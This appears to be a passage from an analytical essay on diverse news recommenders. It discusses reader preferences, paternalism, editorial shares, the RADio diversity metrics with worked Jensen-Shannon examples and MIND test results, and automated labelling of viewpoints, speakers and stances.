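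The 45% don't clearly support or oppose normative diversity. Somebody who wants neutral reporting might welcome an article that quotes both the mayor and the tenants, but dislike a list that pairs a column by the mayor with one by a tenant. The question was also about sources, and a reader can distrust partisan newspapers but enjoy a range of opinion within a single newspaper. The answers do suggest that a publisher shouldn't expect much demand for a list whose main selling point is that it challenges people.

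Readers are also wary of software choosing their news. In the Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025), close to half of respondents in 27 markets were comfortable with automated news selection, fewer than for weather, music or online television. Some of those who objected were afraid of missing important stories, which is a reason for editors to intervene. Others suspected manipulation or disliked anyone choosing for them. "I don't like news to be imposed on or chosen for me," said a 56-year-old man in Argentina. An editor who promotes neglected voices might reassure readers who fear missing stories but annoy those who don't want anyone choosing their news.

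Evidence on readers' behaviour mostly concerns topics. In Park's logs, the largest category made up 37% of recommended items but 69% of clicks. Much of this gap arose because the app recorded far more recommendations than clicks. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for 251 users with enough data, the largest category's share was only about seven percentage points higher among clicks. Users did not necessarily reject the recommended variety, since 65% of all clicks came from headline sections, and only 11% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in the user's recommendation list for that day.

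Kim and colleagues measured stated and revealed preferences in the same people. They showed young American adults a mock social media feed of eight posts for a minute, then asked them to divide ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them more. In interviews, 20 participants then built a feed for a fictional person from 15 posts. Their feeds favoured trustworthy sources and mixed left and right about as much as a feed ranked by engagement.

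This is encouraging, but the experiment can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded the four people who didn't have one. They also deliberately made the pool of posts politically mixed, and people may choose worthier reading for a fictional person than for themselves. The safest conclusion from this evidence is that many readers value quality and dislike obvious bias, while a much smaller group wants to hear from opponents.

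### The charge of paternalism

Critics of diverse recommenders argue that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that their clicks and settings show what they have decided. On this view, a publisher that uses a recommender to promote other articles, because it believes they will do readers good, replaces the readers' judgement with its own. Critics consider this paternalistic and wrong, even if the articles are excellent.

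Kleinberg and colleagues' model weakens the claim that clicks show what a reader has decided. The nurse's 20 clicks on the murder trial are hardly a considered judgement about the value of crime news. But the model doesn't justify ignoring the nurse's settings, which are the closest thing the publisher has to a deliberate decision by the nurse.

A publisher may also deny that it is acting for the reader's own good. Showing the refugee charity's article so that refugees are heard, for example, mainly benefits the refugees. That isn't strictly paternalism, but the publisher is still using the reader's attention for a purpose the reader did not choose. A commercial site has no public mandate to justify this, but it could at least tell people about its policy before they subscribe.

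Defenders of diverse recommenders often reply that no ordering is neutral. DiResta and Kramer (2026) write in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* that "there is no value-free algorithm in the first place". Even a feed that puts the newest posts first favours whoever posts most often. On a news site, some story has to take the top left corner and get the extra clicks that come with it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a recommender trained on clicks doesn't steer readers. It shows that the publisher must choose an ordering, but not that every ordering respects readers equally. If the nurse asks for the newest stories first and the site quietly moves the mayor's column up, the site can't justify the change by saying that newest-first would have been biased too.

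Another reply is that editors have always selected the news. Few people feel wronged when the front page leads with a budget they would rather not read about. This reply works well for an editorial choice that every reader gets, but it weakens the more the choice depends on what the publisher knows about one person, because a personalised list is less open to public criticism than a front page.

The remaining reply is that promoting an article leaves readers free to choose. Promotion is a nudge, a change in placement or presentation that steers choice without removing options, so the nurse can still scroll past the shelter article. *Nudging towards news diversity* (Mattis, Masur and colleagues, 2022) proposes five nudges for news recommenders and a framework for assessing the benefits and limits of each.

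Some nudges rely on habit, such as moving an article to the top of the page, where readers usually start. Others give the reader something to think about, such as a note that reads "you have read only opponents of this plan." In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, moving the article works mainly on the impulsive self and the note on the deliberate one, which makes the note easier to defend against the charge of paternalism. *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation* (Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen, 2024) cites studies in which explanations and interactive controls changed both what people intended to read and what they read, but it found that researchers rarely test these features on live news sites.

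The freedom to choose means less when the alternatives are hard to find. In a list of five, the article replaced by the shelter story may not appear anywhere else on the page. Readers may also not notice the change, which would make it hard to opt out. Loecherbach and colleagues found no correlation between how varied the topics on the site were and how varied readers thought they were.

### Covert political steering

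If all of these replies justify a diverse recommender, they also justify one that targets undecided readers to promote its owner's view. Suppose the newspaper's owner supports the shelter, and the recommender works out who is undecided and puts the mayor's column at the top for them alone, under the heading "Recommended for you". The owner could still say that no ordering is neutral, that editors have always selected stories, and that everyone is free to scroll past.

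Unlike an honest publisher, the owner wants readers to reach a particular conclusion and relies on their not knowing this. A publisher can avoid this by applying the same rule to every side, telling readers what the rule is, letting them turn it off, and never counting a change of opinion as success. It can also ask whether it would be comfortable printing the rule beside the list. For example, it could comfortably print "We show everyone at least one article from a side they haven't read", but not "We show undecided readers the mayor".

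A rule that treats both sides alike can still give one side more exposure. Suppose 70 readers have opened only articles by opponents of the shelter and 30 have opened only articles by supporters. If the recommender shows each reader one article from the other side, supporters get 70 extra recommendations and opponents get 30. Opponents might well call that a campaign. The publisher can defend the rule if it announced the rule in advance and would apply it the same way to a plan that most of the town supported. If it adopted the rule the week before the council vote, readers would have good reason to be suspicious.

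### Three policies for one reader

A publisher can follow clicks, follow readers' stated wishes, or reserve a fixed share of the list for editorial choices. For the nurse, a list of five might look like this:

| Policy | List for the nurse | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follow clicks | Five reports on the trial | The nurse misses the shelter decision |
| Follow stated wishes | Three health stories, two on the council | The nurse might open none of them |
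| Reserve one place in five | Four reports on the trial, one article on how to object to the shelter | The nurse never asked for the fifth article |

Following clicks requires nothing of readers, which is an advantage because few of them ever change a setting. Clicks can also predict what people will read better than their stated interests do. In the Dutch study, people's choices over the previous three days predicted whether they would choose stories about domestic or foreign politics, but their stated interest in those topics didn't. For sport, stated interest was predictive and recent choices weren't. One drawback is that frequent readers produce more clicks. The Reuters Institute found that people who prefer news that shares their views are more likely to read news many times a day, so a model trained on everyone's clicks probably learns more from them than from the less active 45%.

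Following readers' stated wishes respects their autonomy most directly, but it is hard to implement. Subscribers to POPROX, the research newsletter, rate 14 topics from "not at all interested" to "very interested". Higley and colleagues treat a written definition of each topic as if it were a headline and score new articles by how closely they match it. The system scores interest and disinterest separately, subtracts one from the other, and merges the resulting ranking with one based on clicks. The team found no clear way to weight the two rankings and still relies largely on reading the results and judging whether they look right.

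Controls may also make reading narrower. On the Dutch test site, the 42 people who could set their own topics read a smaller range than people who got a random selection, even though the site left three of the nine places unpersonalised. In this group, people with broader interests read more broadly, a link that did not appear in the other groups. Higley and colleagues also worry that more control could mean fewer informative articles.

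MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, gives users extensive control over what they see. They can use sliders to set how much of their feed comes from accounts they follow and how much from popular posts, and how engaging, constructive and political it should be. More than 60,000 people use the feed daily, but they chose a service built around its settings, and MySky's makers stress how powerful defaults are. On a general news site, the default settings will determine what most people see.

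Reserving an editorial share keeps important stories in the recommendations whatever readers click on or choose in their settings. It is also easy to explain: "Our editors choose one of these five articles for everyone." However, no theory of democracy or preference determines whether the share should be a tenth or a half. The number of reserved places can also be misleading, because position affects how often readers select an article. A reserved place at the bottom of the Dutch site's grid would have attracted about a quarter as many selections as one at the top. A publisher should therefore specify the position as well as the number, and measure how many readers see the article.

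The policies can be combined. Most newspapers could sensibly start by letting settings limit what the click-based model can recommend and adding a small, clearly marked editorial share. A public broadcaster could justify a larger share than a football site, but any publisher would find a hidden share harder to justify.

### When instructions and later clicks disagree

Large platforms now also face a problem that comes from combining policies. In October 2026, Meta introduced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. TikTok has topic controls and keyword filters, and Threads lets people give its algorithm instructions in a public post. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, asks what should happen when someone's later behaviour conflicts with such an instruction. Meta says it combines instructions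 with existing signals, and TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

Suppose the nurse's "no crime" setting subtracts five points from every crime story, and each click on a crime story adds one point. If the nurse then follows six links to coverage of the trial from friends' messages, crime stories return to the recommendations, although the nurse never changed the setting. Trattner gives a similar example of someone who reads intensively about an illness while a friend awaits test results. The feed keeps showing stories about the illness even after the results prove reassuring.

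Trattner proposes three requirements. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. People should be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile. Platforms should also explain what they will show instead. Softer requests such as "show less" can remain adaptable as long as their meaning is clear. These are good rules for news sites too, and a publisher can check whether it follows the first by counting how often a paused topic comes back early.

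European law requires less than this. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any ways users can influence them, and the largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. The Act is aimed at services that distribute other people's content, so these rules generally wouldn't apply to a newspaper that recommends only its own articles, though it could adopt them voluntarily.

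Trattner's first requirement can conflict with an editorial share. If the nurse pauses local politics for a month and the council schedules the shelter vote then, the editors may want to recommend the story anyway. Overriding the pause without saying so would mislead the nurse. The newspaper could keep the story out of the nurse's personal list and run it on the front page that everyone sees. It could also state any exceptions when the nurse sets the pause, for example "we will still show you public safety warnings and upcoming local votes".

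## Turning the purpose into a measurement

A publisher that has chosen a purpose and decided how much of the list to give it needs a way to check whether its recommender serves that purpose. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five metrics for this. Two later papers, *RADio* (2022) and the longer RADio* (2024), redefined all five using a single formula.

### The five metrics

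Each metric takes one feature of a recommendation list and compares it with the same feature somewhere else:

| Metric | Feature | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Topics, or how hard the articles are to read | The reader's own history |
| Fragmentation | News events | Other readers' lists |
| Activation | Strength of emotion | All available articles |
| Representation | Viewpoints or political actors | All available articles |
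| Alternative Voices | Speakers from minority or marginalised groups | All available articles |

Calibration measures how closely a list of recommendations matches what the reader has read before. It measures topic and difficulty separately because a nurse, for example, may want demanding articles about medicine but simple ones about tax.

Fragmentation shows whether readers hear about the same events. If one reader gets the mayor's column about the asylum shelter and another gets the tenants' complaint, Fragmentation stays low because both articles cover the same event. In principle, the metric compares every pair of readers, but a site with 100,000 readers would have about five billion pairs, so RADio samples them at random.

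The Activation metric is based on the theory that emotional writing moves people to act. Software rates each text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the metric ignores the sign. A furious article at −0.8 and a joyful one at 0.8 therefore count the same. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite research that links anger to collective action, but they acknowledge that anger can also make people withdraw.

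Representation and Alternative Voices can count the same article differently. An article that quotes an ethnic-minority shop owner expressing the majority opinion counts towards that opinion under Representation and towards minority speakers under Alternative Voices.

### What each model of democracy expects

RADio* gives the following targets for the four democratic models. "Low" means the list closely matches what it is compared with, "high" means it differs a lot, and a dash means there is no target.

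| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

Recommendation lists may differ greatly between readers under the liberal model, whereas in the participatory model everyone should hear about the same main events, through articles whose difficulty suits each reader.

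For Representation, each target describes a mix of viewpoints. "Reflective" means the proportional shares described earlier, but with the proportions taken from the publisher's articles instead of public opinion. "Equal" means the equal shares described earlier. "Inverse" gives the most space to the rarest viewpoint. If 70% of the articles about the shelter oppose it, 25% support it and 5% argue for ordinary homes, a strictly inverse mix would be about 6%, 16% and 79%. Few editors would want that, particularly if the rarest viewpoint belonged to a fringe party.

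The targets are not fully settled. Vrijenhoek's 2026 thesis adds a "medium" target on Alternative Voices for the deliberative model, on the grounds that minority speakers should have equal representation. The text of *Recommenders with a mission* also calls for low Fragmentation under the critical model, but its table has a dash there. None of the versions defines low, medium or high numerically, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues say they did not intend RADio to supply thresholds.

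### One formula for all five

The original metrics were hard to compare because they used different scales. Activation ran from −1 to 1, Calibration had no upper limit, and Alternative Voices was a ratio in which 1 meant balance. Only Fragmentation depended on the order of the articles, although readers are much more likely to see the first article than the tenth.

RADio, whose name stands for "rank-aware divergence metrics to measure normative diversity", replaces these with one procedure:

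1. Choose a feature and sort its possible values into categories. For Alternative Voices, the categories are minority and majority speakers.
2. Choose a context, which is whatever the list should be compared with. P(x) is the share of the context that falls into category x.
3. Give the article in position i of the list a weight of 1/i, so that the first article counts 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Q(x) is the total weight of the articles in category x, divided by the total weight of the whole list.
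4. Calculate how far Q lies from P.

The last step uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both mixes with the mix halfway between them:

M(x) = (P(x) + Q(x)) / 2

JS = ½ Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x))

Score = √JS

Σ adds up the results for all categories, and a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The logarithm log₂ counts doublings, so it is 1 if a category is twice as common in one mix as in the other, 0 if it is equally common and −1 if it is half as common.

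A simpler measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares P with Q directly: Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). This causes trouble in short lists, because the result is infinite if the context contains a category that the list lacks. It also changes if P and Q swap places. Using the halfway mix M solves both problems, since M contains every category found in either P or Q. (RADio also blends a tiny amount of each mix into the other, which prevents division by zero.)

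The score is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Taking the square root makes the score a proper distance, so the distance between two mixes is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

The 1/i weights fall steeply. In a list of nine, the first article counts nine times as much as the last, but on the Dutch test site described earlier, readers chose the article in the top corner only about four times as often as the one in the bottom corner. Vrijenhoek and colleagues considered gentler weights, which would give the first of five articles 34% of the total weight instead of 44%, but chose the steeper ones because people read so little of what a news site offers. A publisher that knows how many readers see each position could base the weights on those figures instead.

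### A worked list of five

Suppose 20% of a site's articles quote minority speakers and the other 80% quote only majority speakers. The recommender shows five articles, and only the last one quotes a minority speaker.

The five weights are 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 and 0.2, and add up to 2.283. The minority article's weighted share is 0.2/2.283, or 0.088, which leaves 0.912 for the majority. The halfway mix is 0.144 minority and 0.856 majority. Comparing the supply with this mix gives 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.144) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.856), or about 0.017. Comparing the list with it gives about 0.021. The average is 0.019, and its square root is 0.14.

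Moving the article changes the result:

| Position of the minority article | Weighted share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Fourth | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fifth | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Not in the list | 0 | 0.33 |

Without the weights, each of the five lists with a minority article would score exactly 0, because one article in five is 20%, the same share as in the supply. With the weights, the list with the minority article in second place comes closest to matching the supply.

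### A distance has no direction

The critical model's target for Alternative Voices is a high score, because its purpose is to let minority speakers be heard. Yet the list that leaves them out scores 0.33, more than any list that includes one. A list that includes them would have to give them about 57% of its weight to score as high, nearly three times their share of the supply. Even a list with minority speakers in first and fourth place scores only 0.31.

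This happens because the score measures how far a list is from the supply but not in which direction, so it rises whether the list has too few minority speakers or too many. A "medium" target has the same weakness, since a list with one minority speaker in last place and a list with minority speakers in the last three places both score 0.14.

The highest possible score in this example is 0.78, for a list of only minority speakers, so a system designed to maximise the score would not exclude them. The risk of excluding them is greater when a publisher compares several existing recommenders and picks the one with the highest score. If all the recommenders show few minority speakers, the one with the highest score may be the one that shows the fewest.

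Activation has the same problem. The original version subtracted the supply's average emotional strength from the list's, so a negative number meant a calmer list. RADio's version doesn't show whether the list is calmer or more heated than the supply. For a tabloid with mostly emotional articles, the deliberative model's "low" target would favour a list as emotional as the rest of the site, although calm writing fits that model better.

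The "high" target for Alternative Voices made sense when Vrijenhoek and colleagues first set it. Their original metric was this ratio:

Alternative Voices = (q⁺/p⁺) / (q⁻/p⁻)

Here q⁺ is the number of times the list mentions people from minority groups, and p⁺ is the number of times the whole supply does. The symbols q⁻ and p⁻ are the same counts for everyone else. The ratio is 0 if the list leaves minorities out, 1 if it matches the supply and more than 1 if it favours minorities. The paper's text mistakenly says that a value above 1 means more people from the majority. RADio replaced the ratio with a distance but kept the word "high".

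Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn several times that a higher score isn't necessarily better, but they do not mention that exclusion can raise the score. In an example about a website section called "A different perspective", they say that under critical principles, divergence should be high on both Representation and Alternative Voices.

*Recommenders with a mission* had already used a better approach for Representation. It reversed the mix of opinions in the supply and looked for a list close to the result, rather than one as far as possible from the supply. The stated reason was that tiny differences can produce enormous KL values, but the approach also specifies the direction in which the list should differ from the supply.

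A publisher could therefore repair Alternative Voices in two ways. It could go back to the ratio, adding the position weights, or it could set a target share for minority speakers and aim for a low distance from that. This is how both would work with a target of 40%:

| Minority speakers in the list | Distance from supply | Weighted ratio | Distance from 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 0.22 | 3.1 | 0.03 |
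| Last three places | 0.14 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| Last place | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| None | 0.33 | 0 | 0.49 |

Both repairs rank the four lists sensibly, unlike the distance from supply. The target also has the advantage that editors have to choose a number and defend it.

In *D-RDW*, Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025) built a recommender around such targets. In one configuration, 15% of the articles in a list mention only governing parties and their allies, 15% only opposition parties, 15% both, 15% independent or foreign parties, and 40% no party at all. But they still evaluated the lists by distance from the supply, treating a Representation score of 1 as ideal. No list can reach 1, because its articles come from the supply and so share categories with it. This measure also ranked slightly unbalanced lists, which scored 0.571 to 0.575, above those of their own system, which matched the target's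 balance between the party categories but scored 0.556.

### The test on MIND

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on MIND, Microsoft's record of what a million MSN News users saw and clicked in October and November 2019. They compared four neural recommenders, all trained to predict clicks, with two baselines, one that put the most-clicked articles first and one that put articles in random order. The results below are for the top ten articles, averaged over all lists. NDCG measures ranking accuracy from 0 to 1, and is higher when the articles a user clicked are nearer the top.

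| Recommender | Calibration (topic) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative Voices | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.585 | 0.905 | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.041 | 0.413 |
| NAML | 0.571 | 0.884 | 0.184 | 0.123 | 0.038 | 0.409 |
| NPA | 0.584 | 0.898 | 0.184 | 0.136 | 0.039 | 0.407 |
| NRMS | 0.566 | 0.887 | 0.179 | 0.128 | 0.036 | 0.416 |
| Most popular | 0.653 | 0.892 | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.034 | 0.275 |
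| Random | 0.664 | 0.944 | 0.272 | 0.258 | 0.070 | 0.295 |

The neural recommenders predicted clicks far better than the baselines and stayed closer to each user's usual topics, which is what their training should achieve. The two groups scored similarly on the other metrics. Intra-list distance differed even less, at 0.98 to 0.99 for all four recommenders.

Fragmentation was high for every recommender. The neural recommenders scored 0.88 to 0.90, barely below the 0.94 for random selection, so two users would usually have had few events in common. Yet in the 2022 paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggested that the neural recommenders would suit a public broadcaster with participatory aims, partly because of their low Fragmentation. The 2024 version replaces this example with a publisher that simply wants to match readers' interests, which fits the results much better.

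The very low Alternative Voices scores don't show that minority speakers were well represented. The software used a crude rule that counted people as minority voices if it could not match them to a Wikipedia page, and it found none in most articles. When few of the available articles quote a group, excluding that group completely barely raises the score. If 1% of a site's articles quoted minority speakers, a list that quoted none would score only 0.07, the same score that random selection gets in the table.

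The supply in this test was also limited to the articles that MSN had already picked out for a user on a particular visit, usually no more than 20. In the six days of training data, that selection cut sport from 32% of all articles to 12% of those shown to users, and raised lifestyle from 4.5% to 10%. A low score therefore means that a list resembled MSN's own choices, which may have been narrow already.

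MIND is also a questionable test because it contains a lot of sport, lifestyle and entertainment, while the metrics mostly concern politics and public affairs. *Do you MIND?* (2023) warns that this mismatch may skew the results of experiments on normative diversity.

### Why random selection diverged most

Random selection scored highest on every metric. This is unsurprising for Calibration and Fragmentation, since random selection ignores the reader's history and gives each reader a different list. It seems strange for the three metrics that compare a list with the supply, because a random selection should mirror the supply.

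Random selection matches the supply only on average. Suppose again that 20% of the articles in a large supply quote minority speakers, and a site fills thousands of five-article lists at random. Articles quoting minority speakers will fill about 20% of the slots overall, but about a third of the lists will contain none (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and about a quarter will contain two or more. RADio scores each list separately and then averages the scores. Since no score is below zero, lists with many such articles don't offset lists with none, and the average score is about 0.21.

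Chance explains why random selection doesn't score 0, but not why it scored about twice as high as the other recommenders on Representation and nearly twice as high on Alternative Voices, since their short lists should vary by chance too. The popularity baseline's score of 0.034 on Alternative Voices, the lowest of any recommender, is especially puzzling because many articles had one click or none. The baseline therefore often had to break ties at random, and it was no more accurate than random selection.

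On Representation measured with KL, random selection scored 1.12, while everything else scored between 0.10 and 0.12. KL becomes very large when a list lacks a category that the supply contains, so the random lists must have missed whole categories much more often. That could happen if they were shorter than the others or came from a different set of articles, but neither paper explains the gap.

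Li and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the Ekstra Bladet data, where they filled lists of 20 from more than 4,400 articles. Random selection had the lowest Alternative Voices score, 0.054, slightly below three click-trained models, which scored 0.060 to 0.063. This is closer to the expected result, because chance affects longer lists less.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues also see a problem with taking the MIND results at face value. By the critical model's "high" targets, random selection was the best of the six recommenders, a conclusion they call "moot". They suggest further work to improve the scores, such as training a recommender directly on the metrics. But unless the targets also specify a direction, that training could push a recommender either way.

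### How much the settings matter

RADio* tests how much the results depend on the details of the method. Jensen-Shannon divergence separated random selection from the neural recommenders more clearly than KL did, and its scores bunched less at the low end. In the published figures, the two measures rank the recommenders in nearly the same order, except that the popularity baseline changes places with others on Representation and Fragmentation. RADio* states that the order is the same.

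LSTUR and the popularity baseline had similar Fragmentation scores without position weights. Adding the weights raised LSTUR's score but hardly changed the baseline's, so LSTUR's lists must have differed more between users at the top than further down. The weights also meant that articles after the tenth had almost no effect. When the researchers removed both the weights and the ten-article limit, the three metrics that use the supply fell to exactly 0, because each list then contained every available article.

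To see the effect of other choices, the researchers calculated topic Calibration in several ways for the same recommendations:

| Change | Effect on the Calibration score |
|---|---|
| Use 'American football' and 'baseball' instead of 'sport' | Rises from about 0.6 to about 0.8 |
| Add each user's latest clicks to their history | Falls slightly and varies less |
| Count past recommendations as well as the current list | Falls by 0.06 for neural recommenders and 0.03 for random selection |

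The last change, counting past recommendations, matters most for normative diversity because a month of lists might cover every viewpoint, which a single list of five can't. It therefore gives a fairer assessment of a recommender that shows the tenants on Monday and the refugees on Tuesday. But a reader who visits only on Monday never sees the refugees.

Averages can also hide users a recommender works badly for. Users with short reading histories had significantly higher Calibration scores, meaning their lists matched their interests less well. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest plotting each user's average score to see who consistently gets unusual lists. The same plot for Alternative Voices could show whether some readers almost never encounter minority speakers.

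These choices make it risky to compare scores from different papers. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), for example, switches off the position weights. It also uses the name "Alternative Voices" for a measure of how far the frames in a set of articles (the angles they take on their subjects) differ from those in the user's history, which does not capture whether minorities speak in the articles.

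### Choosing the comparison

In her thesis, Vrijenhoek reduces the design of a metric to four questions: which feature to measure, what to compare the recommended list with, whether the score should be high or low, and whether an article's position in the list should count. Editors as well as engineers need to answer them, but many of the staff who tried this at Ekstra Bladet found the metrics hard to interpret.

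The choice of comparison is probably the most important of the four. The supply is convenient because a publisher already has it, and comparing the list with it shows whether the recommender narrows the newsroom's output. But if the newsroom never interviews asylum seekers, a list without them matches the supply and scores 0. A publisher can avoid this by using an outside comparison, such as several competitors' articles or official statistics. Vrijenhoek gives the example of comparing the parties mentioned in a list with their shares in government and aiming for a low score.

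Comparing recommendations with an outside standard involves political assumptions. For example, a target based on each party's share of government would exclude the opposition. An outside standard may also be impossible to meet with any selection of the newsroom's own articles.

The formula also treats all categories as equally different. Replacing one left-wing party with another changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party of the same size. A related problem arises with features measured on a scale, such as emotional strength, because RADio has to divide them into bins. If one bin ends at 0.5, articles rated 0.49 and 0.51 count as different, while articles rated 0.51 and 0.59 may count as the same.

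Even a carefully designed score could fail to measure what its name suggests. Vrijenhoek says researchers still need to check whether the metrics are reliable and whether they agree with people's own judgements of diversity. Until then, a publisher can show editors pairs of lists without their scores and ask which list better serves the stated purpose. If the editors regularly prefer the list with the lower score, the publisher should change the metric before using it to choose a recommender.

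## Labelling articles by viewpoint and by who speaks

Representation and Alternative Voices both depend on labels that news articles rarely have, such as which side an article supports or whether a refugee speaks in it. Editors could label a few articles by hand, but checking every list a recommender produces requires software.

### From raw text to labels

For their test on MIND, Vrijenhoek and colleagues downloaded the articles from the links in the dataset and processed them in five steps:

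1. Score how hard each article is to read, using the lengths of its words and sentences.
2. Group articles about the same event. The software compares the words in articles from a three-day window and gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere.
3. Score the emotional tone.
4. Find the names of people, organisations and places.
5. Look up those names in Wikidata, a free database that anyone can edit, to see which belong to politicians or parties.

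In the shelter example, step 2 should group the mayor's column with the tenants' complaint, because both contain words such as "school" and "shelter". Step 4 should find the mayor's name, and step 5 should find the mayor's party. The column then counts towards that party under Representation, whatever the mayor wrote.

Each step can go wrong. If coverage pauses for a week, step 2 may treat the next article as a new event. Vrijenhoek warns that step 5 could miss Barack Obama if an article says "President Obama", even though it accepts approximate matches, and that an election can make old labels wrong. Errors also accumulate, so if finding a name, matching it and identifying the party each work 90% of the time, all three work only about 73% of the time. Vrijenhoek and colleagues could not measure the error rate because they had no correctly labelled articles for comparison.

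Publishers can use existing tools for some of this work. *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) presents a free toolkit with six functions that add labels of this kind to news datasets in several languages.

### Counting the unknown as minorities

This is how RADio's rule for Alternative Voices, which counts anyone without a matching Wikipedia page as a minority voice, might treat some speakers in the shelter coverage:

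| Speaker | Label | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Refugee who runs the charity, no page | Minority | Yes |
| Engineer who inspected the school, no page | Minority | No |
| Head of the business association, no page | Minority | No |
| Former refugee, now a famous footballer with a page | Majority | No |
| Asylum seeker who shares a film star's name | Majority | No, the software found the wrong person |
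| Asylum seeker whom the article does not name | None | No, the software looks only for names |

The last error may be the most serious, since people who fear deportation or reprisals have good reason to speak anonymously.

In a footnote, Vrijenhoek and colleagues call the rule "largely oversimplified" and say that their paper cannot settle the question. The rule was enough to show that the metric could run, but it measures fame more than power. A publisher that wants to feature people who are rarely in the news could still use the rule under a more accurate name.

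The longer RADio* paper keeps the rule but suggests that later versions could take people's gender, birthplace or ethnicity from Wikidata. That might correct the footballer's label, but the refugee who runs the charity probably has no Wikidata entry. Another option is to guess ethnicity and gender from names. *Recommenders with a mission* had already found that no method covers every minority characteristic or works consistently. It also cites an argument that race and ethnicity are social constructs and that researchers should not treat them as objective differences.

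Databases of this kind have gaps and biases. In *Diversity and bias in DBpedia and Wikidata*, Berendt, Karadeniz and colleagues studied how well such sources cover Belgian political parties between 1990 and 2020. They found that the political right was strongly over-represented in the English version of DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. If a party's politicians are missing from the database, a pipeline like RADio's will undercount the party and may label its politicians as minority voices.

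### Source, party, tone and frame

Viewpoints are as hard to label as speakers, so researchers often use something easier to detect.

The easiest substitute is to label each article by its source. AllSides, a US company that rates media bias, has in-house experts who label outlets as left, center or right after several rounds of review. An aggregator can then copy an outlet's label to all of that outlet's articles. But a conservative newspaper may publish a left-wing columnist, so the outlet's label may not fit every article. AllSides also labels individual articles, and *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) uses 9,830 of those labels as its standard for judging language models. Source labels are useless to a publisher that recommends only its own articles, because every article gets the same label.

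Li and colleagues used party mentions to represent viewpoints and emotional tone to represent emotion. Party mentions suit reports from parliament, but this method counts an article attacking the opposition as an opposition viewpoint. Tone is a weak indicator of position, because "Tenants furious about shelter" and "Mayor furious at shelter's critics" are both negative but report opposing positions. It is also an imperfect guide to style, since a calm report of a fatal fire will contain many negative words.

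Another substitute is an article's frame, or angle, such as cost, crime or fairness. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, used software to assign each article one of 15 frames. The headline "Strict immigration law unfairly targets Hispanics", for example, has the "fairness and equality" frame. The software assigned the right frame to 67% of test articles from the American collection it was trained on, but to only 53% of 300 Portuguese articles. It was particularly weak on morality, fairness and quality of life, which are likely to matter in a dispute about housing asylum seekers.

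Frames also differ from positions. An article about shops losing customers and one about refugees filling vacant jobs support opposite sides, but both could have an economic frame. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) used a richer definition of framing for its experiment on the Dutch platform Blendle, with separate labels for the problem an article describes, its cause, the moral judgement and the proposed remedy.

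People often disagree about frames as well. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (2026), ten people labelled the same migration stories and chose three to six different frames for each. In *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two researchers labelled 100 articles and reached a kappa of 0.57, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the articles, kappa rose to 0.84. So even a carefully made "correct" label can depend on a discussion between two people, and a publisher may do better to allow several frames per article.

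### How well language models detect positions

Stance detection means deciding whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards something. This is difficult with news because reporters rarely state an opinion outright. An article may instead lean one way through its choice of sources or the quotation it ends on, and different parts may lean different ways.

In *Journalism-Guided Agentic In-Context Learning for News Stance Detection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) had two people label 2,000 Korean articles on 47 issues, such as a ban on eating dog meat, as supportive, neutral or opposed. They included only analysis and opinion pieces, since straight news reports are less likely to take a side. The best language model they tested labelled 66% of the articles correctly from instructions alone, compared with about a third for guessing. It was worst at recognising support, and labelled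 fewer than half of the 323 supportive articles correctly. It labelled 128 of them as neutral and 48 as opposed.

The researchers then had a second model label each article's headline, opening, ending and quotations, and gave those labels to the first model. Accuracy rose only to 68%, and the same method reached 61% on German articles. With human labels for these parts instead, one small model reached 84%, so much of the difficulty lies in judging the parts, particularly short quotations.

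Current models can do better than these scores, because Lee and colleagues used small models that were not the best available even in 2025. The same caution applies to *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war in Ukraine. On 150 sentences, two people agreed about stance 86% of the time, while Microsoft's small phi-4 model agreed with one of them 70% of the time and with the other 73%.

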